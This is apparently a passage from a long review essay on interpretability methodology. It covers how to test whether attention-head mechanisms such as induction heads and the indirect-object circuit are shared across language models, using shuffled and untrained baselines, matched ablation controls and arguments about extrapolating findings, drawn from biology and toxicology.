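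### Transformers and state-space models

Comparing models with different designs also tests whether shared design explains a similarity. State-space models such as Mamba carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention heads. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer, at 1.4 billion parameters each.

The overall arrangements differed greatly, with one direction accounting for a large share of the variation in Pythia's activity while Mamba's was spread more evenly over many directions. But at similar depths the two models largely agreed on which tokens were close to each other. Pythia had reached this level of agreement with Mamba after about 4 per cent of Pythia's training. CKA was low on general text and high on sentences that all expressed the same relation, such as a country's official language.

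This comparison is better evidence than any comparison among transformers that shared attention doesn't explain the similarity. Shared training data could still explain it, because both models learned from the Pile, a public collection of text. They also use the same tokenizer, so some of the shared neighbours may just be other occurrences of the same token.

Some of the contrast in CKA may come from sample size, because smaller samples raise CKA by chance. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used about 10,000 tokens of general text, but the collection of facts they used has at most 1,000 facts for each relation. A shuffled baseline for each relation would show how much of the contrast is due to chance.

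### Three baselines for three explanations

The training data can make two models similar without any shared mechanism. The number spikes that Fu and colleagues found, for example, were already present in token frequencies. The test inputs can also make two models appear similar. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, gives the example of one image model that relies on hair and another that relies on eyes. The two may score as similar because most pictures of faces contain both.

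Researchers can measure the effect of training data by building a representation directly from counts, without a neural network. A common choice is to score each pair of words by

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often the words occur together and the other terms are how often each occurs. If "moon" and "night" occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their score is log 8. If two models resemble each other no more than their resemblance to this table would predict, there is no need to suppose that they share anything else.

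| Baseline | Rival explanation it tests | What could still explain the similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled items | Chance, including width, depth and the choice of layers | Design, test inputs, training data |
| Untrained networks of the same designs | Design, together with the test inputs | Training data |
| Statistics of the raw data | Patterns in the data that need no network to find | Design |

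Whether the last baseline tests a rival explanation depends on the claim. Huh and colleagues argue that models converge on this kind of co-occurrence statistic. They found that counting which colours occur together in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement of colours as a language model does. This result supports their hypothesis, but it would undermine a claim that two models share a particular mechanism for handling colour.

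### Shuffled word lists and random islands

Linguists have long used a version of the shuffled baseline. To test whether two languages are related, they can list each language's words for the same meanings and count how many pairs begin with similar sounds. In 1970 Robert Oswalt proposed shifting one of the lists, so that the word for "dog" in one language lines up with a word such as "water" in the other, and counting again. If the correct pairing gives no more matches than the shifted ones, chance could explain the matches. A higher count doesn't prove common ancestry, since borrowing also produces matches.

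Ecologists have disagreed about what a shuffle should leave unchanged. In 1975 Jared Diamond argued that some bird species never share an island because they compete with each other. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 by assigning species to islands at random, without changing the number of species on each island or the number of islands each species occupied. Much of the pattern in the data they examined also appeared in the random versions. Critics objected that competition might have helped determine those fixed numbers, in which case the baseline already contained the effect that Connor and Simberloff were testing for.

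Researchers comparing AI models face the same choice. If they shuffle all 800 of Usama and Chang's problems together, two models can score above the baseline just because both separate mathematics problems from common-sense ones. Shuffling only within each benchmark tests whether the similarity extends to individual problems. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees require this kind of restricted shuffle when items come in groups.

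Evolutionary biologists use a stricter baseline for convergence. They simulate traits that drift at random along a family tree and count how often separate lineages end up alike. A network trained on scrambled text is a closer equivalent than an untrained one, because it goes through training but has no meaningful patterns to learn. An untrained network is a poor equivalent because it hasn't changed at all.

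### Verdict: adopt the shuffle, then add an untrained network

Interpretability researchers should adopt the linguists' norm of computing a shuffled baseline for every similarity score they report. They should repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled items, including the choice of layers, and shuffle within groups if the items are grouped.

The essential baseline for a claim about a mechanism is an untrained network of the same design, searched in exactly the same way as the trained one. If researchers report that the best previous-token head in each Pythia model scores 0.9, they should also report the best score among each model's heads before training. This baseline accounts for larger models having more heads to choose from, and it takes little compute because it needs no training. When the mechanism concerns the content of text, such as numbers or colours, researchers should add a baseline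 from the raw data.

A circuit may account for only a small part of a layer's activity, so a high similarity between whole layers is not evidence that two models share a particular mechanism, even if it exceeds all three baselines. These scores are most useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

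## Testing the causal role in each model

Examining a model more closely means testing what its components do, because an attention head with the right attention pattern may contribute nothing to the task. Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has a head that seems well suited to completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". At the end of the sentence, the head attends about 20 times as strongly to the right name, "Mary", as to "John". In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Yongzhong Xu ablated this head and the four next most selective heads, and the model's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points.

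If researchers only check that two models have similar-looking heads, they could easily report a shared mechanism that one of the models doesn't depend on. They have to intervene in both models to rule this out.

### Ablation with matched controls

The basic test has four steps.

1. Choose candidate heads by a fixed rule, such as the five heads that attend most strongly to the right name. Use one set of prompts to choose the heads and another to test them.
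2. Ablate the candidates and measure how much worse the model does.
3. Ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and repeat this many times with new random choices.
4. Run the whole procedure in every model in the sample, including the choice of heads.

The random heads should come from the same layers as the candidates because, in some layers, ablating even random heads lowers accuracy a lot. One of Xu's tasks was to continue sequences such as the days of the week. In OLMo 1B, all five candidates for this task were in the first layer, and ablating them cut accuracy by 81 points. Ablating five random heads from that layer cut it by 58 points on average, probably because the first layer does basic processing that every task needs. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a strict version of this control, ablating the top 2 per cent of heads in each layer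 and, separately, an equal number of random heads from the same layer.

The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If *k* out of *B* random sets do at least as much damage as the candidates, then

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

However large the effect, the smallest possible *p* is about 0.001 with 1,000 draws and 1/11, or about 0.09, with ten. Xu used ten draws per comparison, so the averages and spreads of those draws are more informative than a count.

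Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found two ways to get this test wrong even in GPT-2 small. The first is to ablate at the wrong point in the attention layer, which computes each head's output separately and then mixes the outputs together. Huang found existing code that set part of the result to zero after the mixing, which removes a little of every head instead of one whole head. On a simple copying task, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (*r* = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

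The other mistake is to rely on accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying problems right and none of the arithmetic problems. Its arithmetic accuracy could not fall any further, and its copying accuracy could stay high even if the model became much less confident in the correct answers. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall in both cases.

After fixing both problems, Huang picked the five most important heads using 100 copying prompts and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets had an effect close to that size. But the heads also mattered for arithmetic, where the average drop was about 0.27. The difference between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (*p* = 0.078),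 and it shrank in a larger rerun (*p* = 0.274). These heads affect copying, but they may be useful for many tasks. Researchers who claim that heads serve one particular task need to test a second task as a control.

In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did look specific to copying. But its developers trained it to imitate GPT-2, so it is not an independent case.

### Lesions and stimulation in animals

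Neuroscientists have long used lesions (deliberate or accidental damage to part of a brain) to find out what that part does, but comparing lesions across species has been surprisingly difficult.

In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events. For years, researchers could not produce a similar memory loss in monkeys, largely because they used tasks that monkeys can learn gradually by habit. In 1978 Mortimer Mishkin succeeded with a task that required monkeys to recognise an object they had seen only once. The monkeys became severely impaired only after losing both the hippocampus and the amygdala, so the amygdala seemed essential. Later experiments traced its apparent role to the cortex next to it, which the surgery had also damaged.

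The choice of task therefore produced the apparent difference between humans and monkeys, and imprecise surgery produced the apparent role of the amygdala. Interpretability researchers can make both mistakes, as the misplaced ablation in GPT-2 illustrates.

Ablation can also disrupt parts that are still intact. In 2015 Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that temporarily silencing rats' motor cortex disrupted a learned skill, yet rats that had permanently lost their motor cortex could still perform it after recovering. They found a similar contrast in songbirds. The sudden silencing had apparently disrupted other regions that could function without the silenced one. Ablated networks don't recover, because their weights stay fixed, so interpretability researchers can't make the same comparison. They can reduce the problem by replacing a head's output with its average instead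 of zero, since later layers may never have received a zero during training.

Many neurons in an area of the macaque brain called MT respond to movement in a particular direction. Lesions there impair a monkey's judgement of motion, and a human patient known as L.M. largely lost the ability to see movement after damage that probably included the corresponding area. The lesions show that both species need this area to judge motion, but not what its neurons' activity represents. William Newsome's group showed that in macaques in 1990 by stimulating MT neurons that preferred one direction, which made the monkeys report movement in that direction more often.

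### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains "Ms Okafor", a previous-token head copies information about "Ms" to the position of "Okafor". When "Ms" appears again, the induction head attends to the position that carries this information.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the score of the token it attends to.

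Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In their 34 transformers, induction heads formed early in training, just as this measure improved sharply. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. They also ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times. They graded their own evidence as follows.

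| Claim about in-context learning | Small models with attention only | Small models that also have neuron layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

This is a good example of how to report a general claim, because readers can see where the causal evidence stops. For large models, the argument was partly that the measurements changed smoothly with size, so the mechanism was probably the same as in small models. Later work suggests that this conclusion holds for one kind of in-context learning but not for another.

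Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied few-shot learning, in which a model sees several examples of a task in its prompt and then has to do a new one. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output carries a summary of the task. To find these, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact examples, and scored the head by how much this helped:

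score = *P*(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − *P*(correct answer, without the replacement).

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both. But function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores, which probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as little as with random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

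The pattern reversed on the measure that compares the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed with model size. Neuroscientists call this kind of reversal a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than either result alone, because an ablation that was simply more destructive should have done more harm on both measures.

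These results rule out the claim that induction heads produce most few-shot learning in larger models for the three families that Yin and Steinhardt tested, none of them above 7 billion parameters. Induction heads may still matter for how few-shot learning develops, because many function-vector heads in the Pythia models started out as induction heads and changed during training.

A model's design also affects how much it relies on induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained models on the same text in the same order. The three they examined most closely were an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, one that started shallow and grew by copying its own layers, and one that applied a block of layers twice. All three showed the same double dissociation, but when the researchers ablated more induction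 heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one on both measures. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the early, shallow version, so counting them as separate discoveries would repeat Galton's problem inside a single model.

Even among small models, the presence of an induction head is a poor guide to how much copying depends on it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with induction scores of at least 0.87 in all eight small models it examined, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Ablating the top head hurt copying significantly more than ablating random heads in three of the models, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 models. Other induction heads may have been enough to sustain copying in the GPT-2 models, so the result doesn't show that they copy without induction.

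In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) ablated five induction heads per model, which removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit from copying. Deleting a two-dimensional part of the residual stream, chosen by analysing how all the heads connect, removed 82 to 96 per cent of that benefit in six models. Induction may therefore depend on a channel that many heads share. But some of the random deletions were also very destructive, so part of the loss may have been general damage.

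*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that induction heads also matter in a model that handles both speech and text. Ablating them reduced in-context learning much more than ablating random heads did. Half of the top 50 heads for speech were not among the top 50 for text.

### The circuit for indirect objects

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. *Subject-suppressing heads* use this to steer attention away from "John", and *name-copying heads* then attend to "Mary" and copy it. The circuit has some two dozen heads, including backups that take over when researchers ablate the main name-copying heads. It also has heads that work against the right answer. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025),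 these also attend to the names but lower the score of the correct one.

Xu looked for four types of head from this circuit in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about a billion of them for each token. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after ablating each type.

| | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
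|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Subject-suppressing heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −4 ± 7 | −7 ± 9 | −11 ± 14 |
| Name-copying heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads from the same layers | +3 ± 4 | −10 ± 9 | −1 ± 5 |

The decisive heads were previous-token heads in Pythia, subject-suppressing heads in OLMo and name-copying heads in OLMoE. The OLMo and OLMoE effects are about three standard deviations larger than the average for random heads. Xu reports no control with ten random draws of heads for the largest effect, an 82-point drop in Pythia. But ablating the same heads left Pythia's accuracy unchanged on another task, completing a date range with a later year, so the model had not simply broken down.

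Accuracy alone is also an incomplete measure here. Ablating the subject-suppressing heads in OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged, but it reduced the right name's average lead over the wrong one in the model's internal score from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore contribute in OLMoE, even though the model can usually get the answer without them.

It is less clear that the three models use different algorithms. Previous-token, subject-suppressing and name-copying heads all belong to the original circuit in GPT-2 small, where they act at successive stages. The three models could follow the same steps but have backups at different stages, in which case ablation would have a visible effect only at the stage without a backup. This explanation fits the results only partly, because backups can't easily explain why ablating previous-token heads raised OLMoE's accuracy by 26 points. But none of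 the four types includes heads that detect a repeated name directly, so Xu may have missed an alternative route.

Pythia has some redundancy. Ablating its name-copying heads alone did not hurt performance, and ablating its subject-suppressing heads alone lowered performance by 33 points. Ablating both groups together lowered it by 53 points, and the wrong name then scored higher than the right one on average. The name-copying heads were apparently useful only once the subject-suppressing heads were gone.

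### One run per model

Xu examined only one training run of each model, as the paper acknowledges, so the results can't separate a difference between families from a difference between seeds. If every new run depended on one of the four types of head at random, whatever its design or data, three runs would depend on three different types 37.5 per cent of the time (4 × 3 × 2 / 4³), so the pattern Xu found would be unremarkable even if the model family made no difference.

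Repeating the test on the nine seeds of Pythia-410m would take little compute and could answer the question, if these models can do the task. Xu suggests that small models can't, reporting that GPT-2 small gets only 13 per cent of the sentences right. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7 per cent for the same model. The gap probably comes from the prompts or the scoring, so small models are still worth trying.

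Xu also claims that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share a decisive type of head with an effect of similar size, but the paper's own results seem to contradict this. In one task, a model reads where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. Previous-token heads were decisive for this task in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. These two models have similar designs and training data, so one would expect this match if circuits depended partly on how developers train a model.

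### When the selection rule fails

The same task shows how a fixed rule can pick the wrong heads. In Pythia, ablating the five selected heads raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token, as many heads do whatever the text says. When Xu excluded such heads, the rule selected a group whose ablation cut accuracy by 16 points. But in OLMo, the same exclusion removed the heads that mattered for the task. A researcher who applies one rule to every model and finds nothing in one of them has therefore not shown that the mechanism is absent there.

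Automated search avoids choosing heads by their attention patterns, but whether it appears to succeed can depend on how the circuit is scored. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) searched for the indirect-object circuit in six models from different families and scored each circuit in two ways. A patching score, based on swapping activity between contrasting prompts, was at least 0.91 out of 1 in every model. The other score measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. It ranged from 1.00 in Phi-2 to 0.24 in Gemma 2 2B, where the search largely failed by this measure.

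The circuits were also very large. The one in Llama 3.2 1B kept 371 of the model's 528 components, and showing that 70 per cent of a model can do a task is weak evidence about mechanism. Seth and colleagues also did not compare the roles of individual heads across model families.

Different search methods can also give different results for the same model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found by one method scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two tests, but its 15 top-ranked components included none of the heads in the standard account. Twelve of the 15 were layers of neurons. Those heads may still have been in the circuit at a lower rank. Even so, researchers who use different methods on two models could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

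Small changes in the prompts matter too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B using sentences with the names in one order. The circuit scored 0.87 on such sentences but 0.54 when the names came in the other order. Because a circuit's score can drop this much within one model, researchers should try several kinds of sentence before concluding that another model lacks the circuit.

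### Heads that pass standard tests but do not transfer

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing what information it carries. A claim such as "both models have a head that selects addition" is about that information, so it needs a test more like the stimulation of area MT. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran four tests on heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

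- whether ablating the head damages the task
- whether a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activity
- whether restoring the head's normal activity repairs the damage
- whether moving its activity into another prompt makes the model do the first prompt's computation.

The attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses for questions about clock times did well on the first three tests. Ablating five of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activity reversed 82 per cent of the effect of ablating it.

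Quirke then took that head's activity from a prompt that asked for addition and put it into one that asked for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209. Activity from another subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338, so the head was carrying something about the prompt in general, not an instruction to add.

None of the heads that Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly, but the tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. A head that failed the test might still carry an instruction that is too weak to override the prompt. When Quirke inserted a known task summary into a prompt that left the task open, the success rate rose from 27 to 80 per cent, but the same method failed when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task.

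This kind of transfer is between prompts within one model, so researchers who want to say that heads in two models carry the same instruction would have to run the test separately in each.

### How general the two mechanisms are

| Level | Induction heads | Indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Well supported: every family tested has heads that pick out the continuation of a repeated sequence | Well supported: all three billion-parameter models score the right name above the wrong one at least 99.6% of the time |
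| Algorithm | Fairly well supported: the matching and copying pattern is widespread, but the detailed causal evidence is mostly from small models | Unsettled: different stages are decisive in different models, with one run of each |
| Components | Weakly supported: the heads' positions and importance vary | Not supported: no type of head is decisive in all three models |

The evidence supports the claim that transformers with more than one layer typically develop induction heads, and that these heads help predict later tokens in a text. It doesn't support the stronger claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning in large models. Researchers can reasonably say that several models can identify indirect objects and contain heads of the types first found in GPT-2 small, but not yet that the models share the same circuit.

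### Verdict: adopt the lesion test and run it in every model

Interpretability researchers should adopt a norm from neuroscience, where a claim about what a part does requires an intervention, with a control, in each species. They can follow it more strictly than neuroscientists, who have to rely on illness, accidents and medical treatment for most evidence about lesions in humans. The test also takes little compute for small models. Huang's whole analysis of GPT-2 small, including the 1,000 random draws, took less than four minutes on an ordinary computer.

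A report should give the result for each model separately, alongside the result for random heads from the same layers, and should use a measure that is not already near its minimum. Researchers should also ablate heads in groups, because backup heads can hide the contribution of a head ablated alone. If the test shows no effect in a model, they should try other prompts and other rules for selecting heads before saying that the mechanism is absent.

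If a head affects the task more than its matched controls do, and this difference is clearly smaller on other tasks, the head contributes to that task in that model. Researchers should claim that it carries a particular instruction or piece of information only if moving its activity into a new prompt has the predicted effect. Few heads have passed that test so far, so most claims about shared mechanisms should be about which tasks the heads contribute to, not what they represent.

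## Extending a finding to models that have not been examined

Researchers need a model's weights to ablate its attention heads. People outside the developers don't have the weights of the strongest models, and nobody has the weights of next year's models. Claims about these models have to rest on evidence from other models, so researchers need a reason to think the examined and unexamined models are alike in the ways relevant to the claim. Biologists need the same kind of reason when they study rats to learn about people.

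### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a chemical causes cancer in rats, and a toxicologist wants to infer that it also causes cancer in humans. The inference is sound only if both species process the chemical in a similar way. But to show that they do, the toxicologist seems to need to know already how the chemical causes cancer in humans, which would make the rat study unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem, called the extrapolator's circle, in the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

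One approach is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Anyone who generalizes a finding from GPT-2 to "language models" without comment is making this assumption. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they then know of no differences that would give them reason for doubt.

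Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model species, step by step. They then compare it with the target species only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the outcome. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates this with a chain of causes:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y.

Suppose exposure to a chemical (C) causes cancer (Y) in animals through a series of steps, and humans are most likely to differ from the animals at step Z and a later step, E. If every effect of C on Y has to pass through E, researchers need to check only whether exposure changes E in humans. If it does, any differences earlier in the chain were too small to block the effect. The evidence that E leads to Y still comes from the animals, and the method shows only that exposure contributes to cancer in humans, not how much.

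### Rats, mice and macaques

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on crops such as peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. People who ate contaminated food had more liver cancer too, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, and testing the poison on people would have been unethical. Biologists therefore compared how the three species break the poison down. All three first turn it into a similar product. Mice then detoxify that product very effectively, but rats and humans don't, so it can bind to their DNA and cause mutations. This made rats a better guide than mice to the poison's effect on humans.

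In a 1974 experiment, all 28 rats that ate food with 100 parts per billion of aflatoxin B1 developed liver cancer, compared with none of 18 rats on clean food. A 1994 study of some 18,000 men in Shanghai found that those with traces of aflatoxin in their urine but no hepatitis B had about 3.4 times the liver cancer risk of men with neither. Men with both had about 59 times the risk.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel does not escape the circle. Biologists learned that humans resemble rats by studying human samples, and Howick and colleagues think this made the rats redundant. That seems wrong, because only the animal experiments connected the earlier stages to the disease. The human evidence, as Howick and colleagues complain, came from laboratory samples and did not include any cancers.

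Their other, more serious objection is that researchers may be wrong about which stage every effect has to pass through. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. In a large trial, 4.5 per cent of patients taking one of two such drugs died of irregular heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent on a placebo. The drugs also set off a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected.

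The same kind of mistake can happen when researchers extend findings from animals to humans. The antibody TGN1412 activates immune cells by binding to a protein called CD28. The part of CD28 outside the cell is identical in macaques and humans, so macaques seemed suitable for testing the drug, and they tolerated doses 500 times the one planned for people. In March 2006, six men in London received the drug and all became critically ill within hours. The developers had compared the protein in the two species, but researchers later found that the important difference was in which cells carry it. Certain memory cells have CD28 in humans but not in macaques.

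### Choosing a model species

Biologists often choose a species because it is convenient. In *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, Athéa and Heck (2026) list cost, speed of reproduction and support from other laboratories among the usual reasons, and ask biologists to state these reasons openly. The most common laboratory mouse is an inbred strain of nearly identical animals that doesn't occur in nature. GPT-2 small plays a similar role in interpretability research.

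Other biologists choose a species to suit their question. Some study a singing mouse from Central America, *Scotinomys teguina*, to learn how brains manage vocal exchanges. Its songs are so unusual that the detailed findings may not apply to any other species, but biologists can compare it with zebra finches, vervet monkeys and humans to find out what vocal exchange generally requires.

Shared ancestry makes transfer plausible, but Athéa and Heck warn that how closely two species are related is an unreliable guide. A protein that is important at the junctions between animal nerve cells has a close counterpart in *Salpingoeca rosetta*, a single-celled relative of animals, but there it is found in the cell nucleus and has an unrelated function. By contrast, turning down the worm counterparts of human obesity genes stopped overfed worms from getting fat. They therefore recommend comparing results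 from several species to judge how far a finding extends, rather than assuming the answer in advance.

An inference is safer if the target has relatives on both sides of it in the family tree. The extinct dinosaurs sit between birds and crocodiles, their closest living relatives. Both have four-chambered hearts, so palaeontologists infer that those dinosaurs did too. The same reasoning suggests that the first dinosaurs laid hard-shelled eggs, as birds and crocodiles do, but in 2020 Mark Norell and colleagues reported that they probably laid soft-shelled ones. Hard shells had apparently evolved separately in the bird and crocodile lines.

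Researchers who find a mechanism in a small and a large model of one family can expect it in the sizes between. This doesn't help outsiders with a frontier model, because it is larger than any model they can examine, so all their evidence comes from smaller ones.

### Transfer across training and size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found encouraging early evidence that small models can be a guide to larger ones. They searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 checkpoints each. They used four simple tasks, including identifying indirect objects and making a verb agree with its subject. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

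Individual heads changed function during training, so checking a head at an earlier and a later checkpoint can be misleading about what it does in between. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task. Someone who checked the head only at 2 billion and 100 billion tokens would have concluded that it never copied names.

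The algorithm was more stable. Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps. For each step, they compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed. Across checkpoints and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70 per cent at the final step. But the smallest of these models did not use the heads that directly detect a repeated name, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

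This is good evidence for transfer within Pythia, but with a score of just over half, other components could contribute nearly as much. All the models also belong to one family and learned from the same data. GPT-2 small, which is outside that family, has heads that work against the right answer, but their counterparts in Pythia help by lowering the wrong name's score. Xu later found that different heads were decisive in three families, which is another reason not to extend the result beyond Pythia.

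### Architecture or size?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each attention head computes its own keys, which help determine where it attends, and its own values, the information it copies. Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values.

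Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, most damaging first, and counted how many it took to do 80 per cent of the possible damage.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | no working circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models knew | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh's text gives eight instead of one for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is, and that many large models may therefore be easier to study than researchers assume.

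The counts may not be comparable between models. Removing a shared set of values silences every head that uses it, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B. If Venkatesh removed shared values, as the paper's explanation suggests, six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have silenced up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The advantage for induction would then disappear. The gap for shared facts is too large to explain this way, but Pythia-6.9B needed only four ablations when Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it could recall.

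The controls are also weak. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both indirect objects and factual recall was in the first layer, but Venkatesh compared it only with heads from other layers. The damage may therefore show only that these models depend on their first layer in general.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in their data, tokenizers and training methods, and that only matched models with and without grouped attention could isolate its effect. Where a circuit sits depends on model size, or on something that changes with size. The most important head for identifying indirect objects was in the last layer of the smallest Qwen model but in the first layer of the other two, so a researcher who extrapolated from the smallest model would have looked in the wrong layer of the larger ones.

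Earlier results from Llama also count against grouped attention as the whole explanation. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) scrambled the name of a fact's subject, then restored one part of the model at a time to see which restored the right answer. Early blocks of neurons mattered most in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, while early attention did in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama 3.2 also uses grouped attention, so grouping alone can't explain why Qwen relies on attention to recall facts. Choe and colleagues did not count the attention heads involved, so Llama's circuits could still be as concentrated as Qwen's.

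The Qwen pattern also appears in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen model further. The evidence therefore comes from a single lineage.

### Models that outsiders can't open

As of December 2026, the best models with downloadable weights are some months behind the best public ones, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Interpretability research lags further behind, and the causal comparisons of induction heads and the indirect-object circuit described so far cover models of at most about 7 billion parameters.

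Outsiders cannot carry out Steel's second step on a closed model, because they cannot see any stage between the prompt and the answer. Occasionally the output provides evidence about the mechanism. For example, a network that adds by the pizza method should be less confident for some pairs of numbers than for others, and anyone who can see its probabilities can check this. But another mechanism could produce the same pattern, so such a test is better for ruling out a mechanism than for confirming one.

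Extending a finding to models that don't exist yet is harder still. Khosrowi distinguishes between explaining an effect already observed in the target and predicting one that hasn't been observed. The aflatoxin case involved explanation, because people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer. Khosrowi's example of prediction is a plan to hand out mosquito nets in a place that has never had them. The nets may have worked elsewhere, but residents might use them for fishing, and existing health records can't show whether they would. Similarly, outsiders can observe what a closed model does, but nobody can observe a model that hasn't been trained.

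Developers can test their own models directly. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind applied standard circuit methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. According to Venkatesh, the methods still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components represented. Outsiders could publish a prediction with the code to test it, and ask developers to run the code and report the result. Developers could do this without releasing any weights.

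### Predicting a new family in advance

The strongest test available to outsiders is to predict what they will find in a model family that played no part in forming the claim. They should publish the prediction, the models it covers and the result that would refute it before anyone looks. For Venkatesh's hypothesis, the prediction might read:

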